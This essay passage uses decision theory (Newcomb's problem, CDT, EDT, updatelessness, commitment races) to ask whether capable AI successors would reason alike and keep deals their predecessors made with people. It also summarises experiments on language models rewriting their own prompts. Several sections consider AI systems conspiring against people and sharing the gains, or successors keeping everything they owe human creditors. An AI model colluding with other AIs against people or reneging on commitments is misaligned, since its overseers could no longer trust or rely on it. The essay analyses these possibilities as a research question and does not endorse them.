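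A small calculation shows how accuracy could produce agreement. Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 60% of the time, they agree in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases, barely more than the 50% expected if both guessed at random.

| | Second model right 60% of the time | Second model right 80% of the time | Second model right 95% of the time |
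|---|---|---|---|
| **First model right 60% of the time** | 52% | 56% | 59% |
| **First model right 80% of the time** | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| **First model right 95% of the time** | 59% | 77% | 90.5% |

The effect is larger on questions with many possible wrong answers, because two models that are both wrong will rarely choose the same wrong answer. With ten options and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, two models that are each 60% accurate agree about 38% of the time, and two that are each 95% accurate agree about 90% of the time.

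But models that learn from the same text may make the same mistakes, in which case step 3 fails. Two weak models that make identical mistakes could agree on everything. How much real models' mistakes overlap is an empirical question.

Agreement is also not enough to establish the kind of correlation that gives an agent a reason to cooperate. Suppose an agent starts out thinking that yes and no are equally likely to be the right answer. If it concludes yes, that is evidence that yes is right, and so that the other model will also conclude yes. If both models are right 95% of the time, the other model's probability of saying yes is 0.81 higher than if the agent had concluded no. The gap falls to 0.18 if one model is right 60% of the time and the other 95%, and to 0.04 if both are right 60% of the time. The copy dilemma requires a gap of more than 0.5, and of these three pairs only the two 95%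 models have one that large.

The schoolgirl is in that position before she does the sum. Once she is sure the answer is 39, she expects the boy to write 39 whatever she writes, so the gap is zero. Growing capability therefore has two opposite effects on an EDT agent. It makes the agent's answers match those of other strong reasoners, but it also makes the agent more likely to know the right answer before it acts, and then its choice is no longer evidence about theirs.

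### More thought, worse results

Step 2 seems sound when the best action doesn't depend on what other people are thinking. When it does, thinking harder can lead everyone away from the result they all want.

The mathematician Bob Wolf, a friend of Hofstadter's, invented an example in which twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes the button gets $100. If nobody pushes, all twenty get $1,000, but if anyone pushes, those who held back get nothing. Someone who treats the others' choices as independent of hers should hold back only if there is more than a 10% chance that all nineteen of them will. That requires each of them to be at least 89% likely to hold back.

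A player may start out sure that nobody would be silly enough to push. Then she thinks that one of the twenty might waver. This makes her waver a little, so she supposes that everyone else is wavering too, which is a much better reason to push. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and suspected that amiable slow thinkers might all collect $1,000 while sharp logicians all collected $100.

The logicians in this story have become alike, as the argument predicts, in that they all push. So even if capable successors converge, they might all keep their predecessors' promises or all break them.

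### A predecessor outside the group

Ruthenis says that people would not belong to the group of similar reasoners. The essay compares strong AI systems to two criminals who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi when the police question them separately. A third criminal, whom they know less well, tells a different story, which stands out as a lie. This can happen even if the other two wish him no harm, because neither side can guess what the other will say. People are in the third criminal's position because they don't know which methods of reasoning the strong systems will arrive at.

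The table also includes a weak predecessor, one that is right 60% of the time. It agrees with a successor that is right 95% of the time in only 59% of cases, and with a perfect one in 60%. Shared mistakes raise agreement only a little. Even if the predecessor makes every mistake the successor makes, it also gets another 35% of all questions wrong, so the two agree at most 65% of the time. If the decision is whether to pay a debt of this kind, and people accept the deal 90% of the time when the predecessor would pay and 80% when it would not, agreement of 59% to 65% justifies paying only about 2% to 3.5% of the successor's gain. Agreement of 90.5% would justify about 9%, but the successor agrees that often with its equals, which did not make the deal.

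These accuracies are invented, and a predecessor might be very good at this question and weak at others. But the calculation shows why strong models could come to decide alike and still decide differently from their predecessors. An improved model becomes more like other good reasoners partly by no longer making its predecessor's mistakes, which also makes it less like its predecessor.

If strong models are correlated mainly with one another, each would want them all to follow the policy that suits strong models. Ruthenis expects them to conspire against people and share the gains. None could secretly plan to cheat the rest, because the others would come up with the same plan and the conspiracy would fail. They might instead share a policy of honoring their debts to people, but only if they had something to gain from it, such as the trust of people whose help they still needed.

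Ruthenis also thinks that hostile AI systems could ally without having similar decision procedures. Colonial powers that hated each other still divided up territory at the expense of the people living there, because they negotiated with each other far more often than with the locals. So if several companies' successors joined forces against their human creditors, that would not show that the successors' reasoning had converged.

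Step 5 also has a timing problem. The argument describes what happens as reasoners become extremely good, but an agent may have to make an important decision well before then. If committing first gets an agent better terms, agents will be under pressure to commit while they still reason badly and differently from one another.

### Whose winnings to count

People who agree that there is a best action can still disagree about what "best" means. Ruthenis writes that the correct action would be obvious to an omniscient observer. In Newcomb's problem, such an observer can see inside box B, and whatever it holds, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking only box B. Someone who favours taking one box will reply that the observer also knows what box B would have held if the agent had been the sort to choose differently. More accurate forecasts would not settle which comparison matters.

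Yudkowsky and Soares propose to settle the question by comparing how much money agents end up with. In their view, CDT agents lose predictably because they misjudge what their other options would have led to. Suppose a CDT agent takes both boxes from a perfect predictor and finds box B empty. If asked what would have happened had she taken only box B, she will say that she would have left with nothing, which requires her to imagine a perfect predictor making an error.

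A CDT agent can see part of the problem herself. Before the predictor makes the prediction, she will sign a binding contract to take one box if someone offers it, because signing causes the million to be there. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) claims more generally that CDT and EDT agents able to modify themselves could correct much of their own poor performance. On this view, a capable agent that started with a bad theory would notice what it was losing and stop acting on that theory.

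Defenders of CDT think Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They can point out that one could equally invent a predictor who rewards only people who always choose the alphabetically first option. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a problem is unfair if it rewards agents for *how* they decide. Newcomb's predictor responds only to *what* she expects them to take, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

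That is a reasonable answer to the charge of unfairness, but counting money still requires deciding which agents to count. A case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss for another purpose shows this. An agent hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. She then gets a letter from an honest and perfect predictor asking for $1,000. Paying would do nothing about any termites. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't.

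Suppose 1,000 agents would pay and 1,000 would refuse, and a tenth of the houses in each group have termites. The letter goes to the 900 payers whose houses are sound, who pay $900,000 in total, and to the 100 refusers whose houses have termites, who pay nothing. Termites do the same damage in both groups, so as a group, the refusers end up $900,000 ahead. But among agents who received a letter, each payer has lost $1,000 and each refuser has lost $1,000,000. An EDT agent who has received a letter makes this narrower comparison and pays, while CDT and FDT agents refuse.

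Philosophers face the same choice in Newcomb's problem. *Newcomb's Problem*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of an essay collection, describes a "success-first" proposal by one contributor, Greene, to judge decision theories by how well they bring about what is of value. Greene points out that applying this test to dispositions to choose favours taking one box, even when both boxes are transparent. If we instead compare agents who already see a full box, those who take both leave with $1,000 more.

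When successors inherit a deal, those that would honour it may do better on average across all the successors people might have deployed, because people may be more willing to deploy them. But among successors that are already running and have made their gains, those that keep everything do better, at least until their reputation suffers. Competition between running systems therefore puts pressure on them to keep everything.

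### Committing without changing theory

A CDT agent's willingness to sign contracts also weakens the claim that competition would eliminate CDT. If the agent can bind herself whenever that would benefit her, she can keep believing in CDT without losing to FDT agents.

Suppose a market is about to offer one of two trades, each with probability one half. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1. In the other, their positions are reversed. A trade goes ahead only if both accept it, and they cannot pay each other afterwards. FDT agents who are confident that they reason alike can accept either trade, which gains each of them $499,999.50 on average. A CDT agent who sees that she is about to lose $1 will refuse. But before the offer, she can publicly bind herself to accept either trade as long as Bob binds himself too, which gives Bob a causal reason to agree. Programs that can read each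 other's code can do something similar with a rule such as "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect."

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT's users don't have to prepare, because they can adopt the best policy on the spot, even in a situation they never foresaw. That would be useful when surprises are common, but it requires the agents' decisions to be strongly linked already. If Alice takes up FDT only when she sees the losing trade, she still needs some reason to think that Bob's choice depends on the same reasoning as hers.

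How much a CDT agent loses also depends on how often Newcomb-like problems come up, and some apparent examples are doubtful. Suppose a job candidate's nerves show in her face, so interviewers can tell how boldly she will answer before she speaks. If she resolves on the way in to be bold, that resolution *causes* her to look confident, and a CDT agent can make it as easily as any other agent. The case looks Newcomb-like because, by the time she answers, her boldness seems to be evidence of a good impression she has already made. If most everyday cases are like this one, an agent could become extremely capable at almost everything and still follow CDT, because nothing would have made it change. Some forms of reinforcement learning even favour CDT-like choices.

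None of this helps people who are relying on a CDT successor to pay, because any commitment it makes comes too late to have influenced their decision to accept the deal.

### Self-knowledge and the tickle defence

Capable agents might also come to act alike even if they disagree about decision theory. EDT and CDT lead to different choices only in Newcomb-like problems, and the *tickle defence* is an argument that a sufficiently reflective agent will rarely face one.

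Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the name "tickle defense" with an agent in Newcomb's problem who feels a tickle if and only if the predictor has filled box B. Once she has checked for the tickle, she can learn nothing more about the box from her own choice, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes.

Nobody has such a finger, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that reflective agents have something equivalent. Whatever the predictor detected in the agent can influence a rational choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows her beliefs and desires, she already has all the evidence that her choice could give her. Khan (2023) illustrates this in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* with the smoking example, replacing the lesion with a gene. An EDT agent who has noticed how much she wants to smoke already has evidence that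 she has the gene. Smoking would add nothing to that evidence, so she may as well smoke.

It is less obvious how an agent would reach this state of self-knowledge. In Huttegger's example, she begins by thinking that the million is 90% likely to be there if she takes one box and 10% likely if she takes two. One box is then worth $900,000 and two boxes are worth $101,000, so she leans towards one. Her leaning is evidence about what the predictor foresaw, and as she takes it into account, her eventual act provides less further evidence.

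The philosopher Brian Skyrms built a model of this process in which the agent often gets stuck. As she becomes surer that she will take one box, the gap between the two probabilities shrinks, until both options look equally good. She stops there, almost certain to take one box but not fully decided. Only an agent who starts nearly certain to take both boxes ends up doing so. Huttegger objects that the stuck agent has no reason to stop thinking just because her options look equally good, since she has more to learn about herself while her act is still evidence about the box. If she continues until the gap has closed, she ends up taking both boxes, whatever she was inclined to do at first.

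In Newcomb's problem, this happens only once the gap falls below about 1/1,000, but in the copy dilemma an EDT agent defects as soon as the gap falls below 1/2. A moderate amount of self-knowledge could therefore end an agent's cooperation with a copy without changing what it does in Newcomb's problem.

Huttegger does not claim that the two theories always agree. The defence fails if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than she does. The philosopher David Lewis accepted the defence for fully rational agents with complete self-knowledge, but he thought a decision theory should also advise everyone else. The defence does not help with the termite letter, since an EDT agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly.

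Khan examines another case, *Death in Damascus*. Death predicts people's movements well and has told a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay a small amount to flee to Aleppo. An EDT agent stays, because Death will probably be wherever she goes, so there is no point in paying to travel. A CDT agent can't settle, because once she expects to stay, Aleppo looks safer, and once she expects to flee, Damascus does. Under some versions of CDT, she should choose at random, fleeing slightly less than half the time. Khan finds that self-knowledge does not reliably lead an EDT agent to do the same. Whether it does depends on exactly how her beliefs change while she deliberates.

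So the tickle defence gives some reason to expect EDT and CDT agents to behave more alike as they get to know themselves better, but no reason to expect them to adopt the same theory. In the copy dilemma, they would converge on defection.

It also suggests how a predecessor and its successor could come to decide differently while following the same decision theory. If both follow EDT, the predecessor may cooperate with its copies while the successor, which knows its own tendencies better, defects. A rival company's CDT model would also defect, so the successor would act more like that model than like its predecessor.

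Self-knowledge does not affect an FDT agent in the same way. Even if the agent knows that it will cooperate with its copy, it still reasons that if their shared procedure gave the other output, both would defect. As agents learn more about themselves, EDT agents could therefore behave less like FDT agents and more like CDT agents.

### One theory, several procedures

Even if all capable agents agreed on one decision theory, they might notice different evidence about each other or use different shortcuts where exact calculation is impossible. The best reply is that agents' shortcuts also improve as they become more capable. If one shortcut works better than the others, capable agents should find it, which seems reasonable to expect for problems that don't involve other agents.

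Bargaining is harder because the best method depends on which agents one meets. Suppose two AIs each claim a share of 100 units, and both get nothing if their claims add up to more than 100. In the first AI's past deals, 70% of counterparts asked for only 20 and the rest asked for 50. Claiming 80 has earned it 0.7 × 80 = 56 on average, more than the 50 it would have got by claiming half. Only half of the second AI's counterparts asked for 20, and the rest asked for 50. Claiming 80 would have earned it 40 on average, so it has learned to claim 50.

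Both have reasoned correctly from what they have seen. When they meet, they claim 130 between them and get nothing.

Even here, most capable AIs might settle on even splits, because more kinds of agents will accept an equal split than an aggressive demand. Evolution seems to have given people a taste for this kind of fairness. But an AI with unusual goals or an unusual history might think an aggressive demand worth the risk. It would be circular to reply that each AI should choose the fair split because the others will then do the same, since that assumes they reason alike.

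An inherited deal leaves less to bargain over because its terms are already fixed. A successor might still decide that its predecessor had accepted poor terms out of weakness and demand new ones. Two equally capable successors could disagree about this because they had dealt with different counterparts.

### Fifty years of Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem since 1969, so their views offer a rough test of whether reflection brings agreement. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* lists 1,071 answers to the question on Newcomb's problem. The other 714 philosophers skipped it or did not know the problem well enough. Of those who answered, 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one box, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking two, and about 30% gave another response, such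 as being undecided. Newcomb's problem was not among the questions on which opinion had moved most since a similar survey in 2009.

Decision theorists agree with one another about Newcomb's problem more than philosophers in general do. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post that breaks down the answers by field, reports that 73% of 48 decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. Among those who took a side, two decision theorists picked at random would give the same answer about 65% of the time. Two philosophers picked from the whole survey would do so about 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

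That is some evidence that studying the problem leads people to agree, but they move towards two-boxing, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider a mistake. The forum post, which also favours one box, calls the specialists "astonishingly wrong" and ranks the fields of philosophy by how well they would do in Newcomb's problem. Most decision theorists would not accept that ranking as a measure of rationality. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, which summarises results collected by Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, finds that groups other than philosophers are more evenly split and tend to prefer one box. Better arguments may have persuaded the specialists, but it may also be that people who already found two-boxing convincing were more likely to enter the field, or that students picked up their teachers' view.

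A supporter of the convergence argument can fairly say that we should expect people to disagree, because they are weak reasoners compared with the AI agents it concerns. A much more capable reasoner might find a consideration that settles the dispute over Newcomb's problem, as a proof can settle a long dispute in mathematics. But mathematicians mostly agree beforehand on what counts as a proof. The two sides of Newcomb's problem agree about what is in the boxes and what each kind of agent will earn, but they disagree about which of those earnings bear on what is rational. Bourget and Chalmers say it is not clear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

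## Testing the argument that reflection and self-modification preserve differences

Unlike a philosopher, an advanced AI agent might be able to rewrite its own mind. If its decision theory keeps costing it money, it could switch to a better one, and agents that started with different theories might all end up with the same replacement. But each agent has to use its current theory to judge which replacement is better.

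*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* considers the objection to its own research that choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision, so it could be left to the system. The paper answers that a CDT agent would fix many of its own faults but leave the rest, because it would see no reason to fix them.

### A rewrite in March

Suppose a CDT agent gets a chance to rewrite itself in March. Two groups of lenders offer it the same terms. Each group studies the agent's code and predicts, with 99% accuracy, whether it will pay back $100,000 in June. If the group expects repayment, it gives the agent $1,000,000 of computing power at once. Nobody can enforce the debt. One group made its prediction in January, and the other will do so in April.

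The lenders in April will study the code the agent writes in March. The agent can expect 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $100,000) = $891,000 if it writes a rule to repay them, and 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 if it writes a rule to keep the money. The rule helps cause the loan, so a CDT agent writes the rule to repay.

January's lenders have already decided whether to make the loan. Let *p* be the probability that they made it. A rule to repay them is worth *p* × $900,000, and a rule to keep the money is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Keeping the money is better by *p* × $100,000, whatever *p* is, so the agent writes an exception for January. In June, the rewritten agent repays the other lenders but not January's, though it owes both groups the same amount.

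The lenders in January may well have foreseen all this, including the exception, and refused the loan. The agent can understand this in March and still have no causal reason to drop the exception, because dropping it would not bring the loan back.

According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a CDT agent that rewrites itself at time *t* will want its new self always to do what would have looked causally best from *t*. The rewritten agent does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after *t* and badly in those that began before *t*. For example, an agent that will face its own copy in a prisoner's dilemma wants to make itself cooperative if it rewrites itself before the copying, but not if it does so afterwards, even though its goals and decision theory are the same at both times.

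According to Arbital's short reference page *Son of CDT*, the rewritten agent treats the moment of its creation as having "magical significance", and any agent it later creates will respect the same moment. So two agents that both started with CDT can differ permanently if they rewrote themselves on different dates, since neither has a reason to adopt the other's date. Suppose one rewrote itself in March and the other in October, and each received a loan in July because of a prediction made that month. The March agent will repay and the October agent won't.

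An agent might drop the exception and write one simple rule for all its debts if the exception were more trouble than January's debts were worth, or if April's lenders would refuse to deal with anyone who cheated January's lenders. Those are ordinary causal reasons, and they matter less when the old debt is very large or the agent no longer needs lenders.

### Deals made before the rewrite

People usually accept an inherited deal before the successor exists. A successor that starts with causal decision theory will therefore find no reason in decision theory to honor the deal, however carefully it reflects.

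There is one way round this. Suppose the predecessor rewrote itself before people studied it, and the successor descends from it by further rewriting. The successor then keeps the predecessor's date, which is earlier than the deal, and it pays. A successor that a company trains afresh has no such ancestry. (What that training does to a model's decision theory is a separate question.)

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* shows how firmly a CDT agent would hold to its exception. A researcher has a copy of the agent's original code, can predict the agent perfectly and is known to be honest. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident of being paid. Before he decides, the agent can rewrite itself to refuse to pay. If the agent would do this, he can predict it from the original code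 and will not release the virus.

A CDT agent declines the rewrite. It reasons that nothing it does now can affect the researcher's prediction, which rests on its old code, and that if the virus comes, refusing to pay would cost $50 million more than paying. If it is sure that the researcher expects it to decline the rewrite, it would even give up $49 million to avoid being changed. So it declines deliberately, not through oversight. Anyone who holds an agent's early code or weights can use them to predict its behavior in this way, whether to extort money or to offer a loan.

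### Agents that began with another theory

The same paper says that EDT is unstable in a similar way, but an EDT agent's choice depends on what it has learned, not on when the lenders decided. Suppose that in March the agent has not yet heard whether January's lenders made the loan. Writing a rule to repay them would be evidence that they predicted repayment, so it compares $891,000 with $10,000 and writes the rule. If the money is already in its account, the rule would give it no new evidence, and it writes the exception. Oesterheld makes the same point about counterfactual mugging, where he would commit to paying even after the coin has landed, as long as he had not heard the result.

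An EDT agent can therefore have a reason to stay ignorant. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), an EDT agent prefers not to look into the opaque box before choosing, because it knows it would take both boxes once it had seen inside. A CDT agent doesn't mind looking, since it will take both anyway. By the same reasoning, an EDT successor might prefer not to read a deal's records until it had bound itself to keep the deal.

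An updateless agent repays January's lenders even when their money is already in its account, but only if it both judges from a standpoint before their decision and takes non-causal links into account. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) analyses FDT as updatelessness combined with a different notion of causality, and an agent could adopt one without the other. An updateless version of CDT still gives in to the researcher who stole its original code.

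| Theory the agent holds in March | Lenders decide in April | Lenders decided in January, agent has not heard | Lenders decided in January, agent has the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Repays | Keeps the money | Keeps the money |
| EDT | Repays | Repays | Keeps the money |
| Updateless, counting non-causal links | Repays | Repays | Repays |

All three agents treat April's lenders alike. Someone who tested them only on new deals might conclude that they had converged, without learning how they treat old ones.

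### Doubting which copy one is

A CDT agent might still repay January's lenders if it were unsure whether it was real or simulated. The lenders may have run a detailed simulation of the agent to predict what it would do in June, and the simulated agent would not know it was simulated. An agent that thinks it may be in that simulation has a causal reason to repay, because its choice there decides whether the real agent gets the loan.

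*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies how far this idea can go. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated. Taking one box then has an expected gain of 0.5 × $1,000,000 and an expected cost of 0.5 × $1,000, for a net gain of $499,500. In the June example, repaying gains the real agent $900,000 if the choice is happening in the simulation and costs $100,000 if it is not. A CDT agent should therefore repay if it puts the chance of being simulated above 10%. This assumes that the simulated agent cares about what the real one receives.

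The right value for that chance is not obvious. Suppose Newcomb's predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the box, and on tails, it simulates the agent and bases the decision on the simulated agent's choice. On one view, heads and tails remain equally likely and the tails half is split evenly between the real agent and the simulated one, so the chance of being simulated is a quarter. The rival view gives equal weight to each copy that might exist, one on heads and two on tails, so the chance is a third.

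Building on that rival view, Cooper and colleagues prove that such beliefs can often be assigned so that CDT permits the policy that was best in advance, though it may permit other policies too. The proof requires the behaviour of predictors and similar agents to vary smoothly (differentiably) with the agent's own probabilities of acting. The result can fail if the dependence jumps, as with a predictor who fills the box only for an agent that is *certain* to take one box. It can also fail if the other parties' actions at different times are linked by more than their policies.

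The result matters because it shows that agents can adopt the same policy even if they follow different decision theories. But "best in advance" has to be judged by EDT's standard. If the predictor based its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth, a CDT agent judging by its own standard from any point after birth would take both boxes, as in the January problem.

The result also looks hard to apply to a successor much more capable than anything people could simulate. Such a successor would have knowledge and abilities that no human-run simulation could have included, so it could be nearly sure that it is not simulated. Cooper and colleagues mention the broader possibility that an agent should identify with anything that acts exactly as it does, even if nobody is running a simulation. But people's rough guess about a future superintelligence would not match its behavior exactly.

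### Priors that evidence does not correct

Even if every capable agent became updateless, they could still follow different policies. Ordinary agents with different prior beliefs tend to agree more as they see the same evidence. An updateless agent also takes in evidence, but it chooses its policy using the beliefs it had beforehand, so new evidence does not remove the differences that come from those beliefs.

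In Oesterheld's version of counterfactual mugging, an agent is asked for $100 if a coin lands tails, and gets $10,000 if it lands heads, provided it is the sort of agent that pays on tails. If its prior probability of heads is *h*, a policy of paying has an expected value of *h* × $10,000 − (1 − *h*) × $100, which is positive when *h* is above about 1%. An agent with a prior of 50% therefore pays. An agent that started out convinced the coin was loaded, with a prior of 0.5%, refuses because its expected value is −$49.50. Even if both agents later examined the coin and agreed that it was fair, they would still act differently.

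The same thing can happen with a debt to people. Suppose two successors inherit identical deals that require paying people 5% of the gain. Under the first successor's prior, people would accept with probability 0.9 if it would pay and 0.8 if it would not, so it is willing to pay up to 11%. The second successor's prior has 0.9 and 0.88, because it began with a lower opinion of people's ability to tell whether it would pay. It is willing to pay only 2.2%, so it keeps everything. Their policies would still differ after both read the full record of how people decided. Agents that become updateless partway through their lives can differ further, because each judges from what it believed when it became updateless.

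These differences may be small in practice. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* notes that acting on one's latest information is usually the best policy, so the prior matters only when someone's behaviour depends on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Capable agents might also settle on similar priors, for instance by preferring simple hypotheses. But the prior does matter for an inherited deal, and a fairly small disagreement about how perceptive people are is enough to change the answer.

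### Racing to commit

Agents can also fix their later behaviour by binding themselves early. Suppose two agents must divide a pie, and one has irrevocably committed to taking 90%. The other does best to accept the remaining 10%. Each therefore wants to commit first, before working out what the other will do, because learning that the other had committed would make it back down. In such a *commitment race*, an agent may bind itself while it still reasons badly, and later reflection cannot undo the commitment.

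A successor worried about exploitation might bind itself early to ignore every claim that arose before it existed. If it later concluded that it should have made an exception for fair bargains, it would be unable to add one. An early commitment to keep its predecessor's promises would be just as hard to undo.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post, argues that agents don't need to rush to commit. An agent has to commit before it reads or simulates the other's commitment, but until then it can think as long as it likes. Each side should choose a demand near half and a measured punishment for overreaching. In the post's example, both sides demand 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, then another half point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so a small misjudgment wastes 6% of the pie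 rather than all of it.

The author soon lost confidence in the argument. On 13 April 2025 the author added a note putting its chance of working at 75%, and three days later added another describing a possibly fatal flaw. A careful agent could gain by adding a clause that it will yield to any opponent that committed rashly before that opponent could have known about the clause. The clause saves the careful agent from some disasters and does not seem to encourage rash commitments. But if all careful agents add it, the rash ones win after all. The author still thinks the scheme can keep small overlaps from turning into disasters.

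Another reply is that AI agents learn many norms about fairness and bullying from the human record, so they won't start out merely calculating their own advantage. An agent that refuses unfair demands on principle gives others less reason to make them. It could also put off thinking about its rivals until it had found a good way to bargain. This would help against opponents who make threats only when they expect to gain from them, but it wouldn't stop an opponent that had already committed to a threat because it expected most others to give in.

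### Hedging between theories

So far each agent has been certain of its decision theory. An agent that is unsure could behave quite differently. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that such an agent should usually do what EDT recommends, even if it thinks CDT is much more likely to be right.

They begin with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes hold doses of a cure for a fatal disease. Box A has one dose. Box B has ten if a 99% reliable predictor expected the agent to take only Box B, and otherwise none. Under EDT, taking only Box B saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both boxes saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both saves one more life than taking only Box B. An agent with 1% credence in EDT and 99% in CDT weighs 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives in favor of taking only Box B against 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 in favor of taking both,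 so it takes both.

Suppose many other agents face similar choices and reason somewhat as this one does. If it takes one box, that is evidence that they will too, which raises the stakes for EDT. The stakes for CDT stay the same, because the agent has no effect on the others. For EDT to outweigh CDT, its stakes must grow by a factor of 0.99 ÷ 0.088 = 11.25. If each of the others is only one percentage point more likely to take one box when this agent does, 1,025 of them are enough. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future, and they expect some fraction of them to reason alike.

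The argument depends on hedging, which means giving weight to a theory one thinks is probably false because a lot would be at stake if it were true. To support hedging, MacAskill and colleagues imagine a $5 book from the year 10,000 that explains the correct decision theory. Not buying it seems reckless when lives are at stake. But if an agent should simply follow whichever theory is correct, it should not buy the book, because under either theory, paying $5 and then acting on that theory is worse than acting on it at once. This also matters for the hope that agents will come to agree through reflection, since an agent that is sure of its theory has no reason to pay for an argument against it.

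MacAskill and colleagues leave it open whether one ought to hedge. An agent may also be unsure how to hedge, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. Their argument also requires the agent to be altruistic, or at least to value what the other agents achieve. They illustrate this with an evil twin who makes the same choices as the agent but wins half as much and gives it to a cause that undoes the agent's good. The twin reduces the stakes for EDT from $9,600 to $4,800 and leaves those for CDT at $10,000. If a misaligned successor wants something few others want, most of the agents it correlates with may be no use to it, or may work against it.

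Even if the wager succeeds, it would not make a successor pay an old debt, because it pushes an agent towards EDT, and an ordinary EDT agent that already has the money keeps it. MacAskill and colleagues say that the argument works for FDT too, so a successor with some credence in FDT could have a reason to pay. It would have to believe that its policy mattered a great deal, which again depends on whether people could tell what that policy was.

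### Models that revise themselves

Experiments on present-day models give a little evidence about whether reflection makes them converge. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt. It drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it and continued or declared itself finished. Some runs told the model to improve itself, some told it to make itself happier, and some gave it no goal. Each model did three runs of each kind, for a total of 54, and most runs had a limit of 20 rewrites.

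| Model | Developer | Runs in which it declared itself finished | Average number of rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 9 of 9 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 9 of 9 | 3.0 |
| Grok-4 | xAI | 6 of 9 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 4 of 9 | 13.7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | Google | 2 of 9 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 1 of 9 | 18.0 |

The choice of model mattered more than the goal it was given for its rewrites. The two Anthropic models behaved alike, but they are from the same generation. OpenAI's two models are more than a year apart and differed clearly. With no goal set, GPT-5.1 stopped rewriting in all three runs and GPT-4o in one. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 rewrites, and it still did not stop.

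The models' written values overlapped more than their habits did. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of the nine runs of every model. Final prompts by the same model had an average overlap score of 0.59, compared with 0.48 for those by different models, where 0 means no shared value terms and 1 means identical sets. The gap is statistically clear but modest. The shared values already appeared in the first rewrite, so further rewriting did not produce them. Stroganov also asked the models about their values without any rewriting. For each of the five models still available, the final prompts were closer to that model's own original answers than to any other model's, which suggests that the models mostly ended near where they began.

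The models may not have reflected much. When Stroganov compared answers written under GPT-4o's successive prompts, a blind judge could not reliably pick the better answers in any of 20 comparisons. The models were also changing only their instructions, not their weights, and a model's behavior may differ from what is written in its prompt.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) surveyed eight models from six developers about human nature, knowledge, morality and similar subjects. The models agreed on around half of the 119 positions in the survey. Six of them also held 60-message conversations with copies of themselves before answering. These conversations shifted their stated beliefs in consistent directions, and several models drifted into what Anthropic has called a "spiritual bliss" state, full of gratitude and abstract spiritual talk. Models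 from different developers therefore ended up in a similar state, but the paper also cites work by Ko and Geiping in which such conversations settled into patterns specific to each model. A 171-word contemplative prompt was enough to shift the models' stated beliefs on more than half of the positions.

Models can also influence one another. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), pairs of models debated who was to blame in moral disputes. When they agreed on a verdict, they cited more similar values, and some models adopted values that only their opponent had mentioned at first. A successor and its predecessor normally wouldn't debate each other, so this is weak evidence about whether they would reach the same view separately.

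In these experiments, models stated their values and beliefs, but none of the experiments tested decision theory by giving them Newcomb-like problems before and after they reflected. Researchers could test this directly by asking models from several developers to write rules for loans like January's and April's, letting them revise the rules over many rounds, and checking whether the models' treatment of January's lenders became more alike.

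## Measuring whether models decide more alike as they improve

Researchers have put Newcomb-like problems to many language models, but have not tested the models before and after a period of reflection. The largest set is DTBench (the Decision Theory Benchmark), which Oesterheld and co-authors first released in 2024. Models of several generations and from several developers have answered the same questions, so researchers can see how the answers change with capability.

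### What DTBench asks

DTBench has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions, most of them by Oesterheld, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test whether a model understands decision theory. Random guessing would score 40% on these. The other 130 have no agreed answer and ask for the model's own attitude, such as whether it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

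Both kinds of question can be asked about a version of the termite letter in which the possible damage is a scandal costing the agent $150 million and the predictor asks for $100 million. A capability question is "What would CDT recommend in this scenario?" The correct answer is to refuse, because paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. The attitude question is "Should the agent pay?" Answering yes agrees with EDT, and answering no agrees with CDT.

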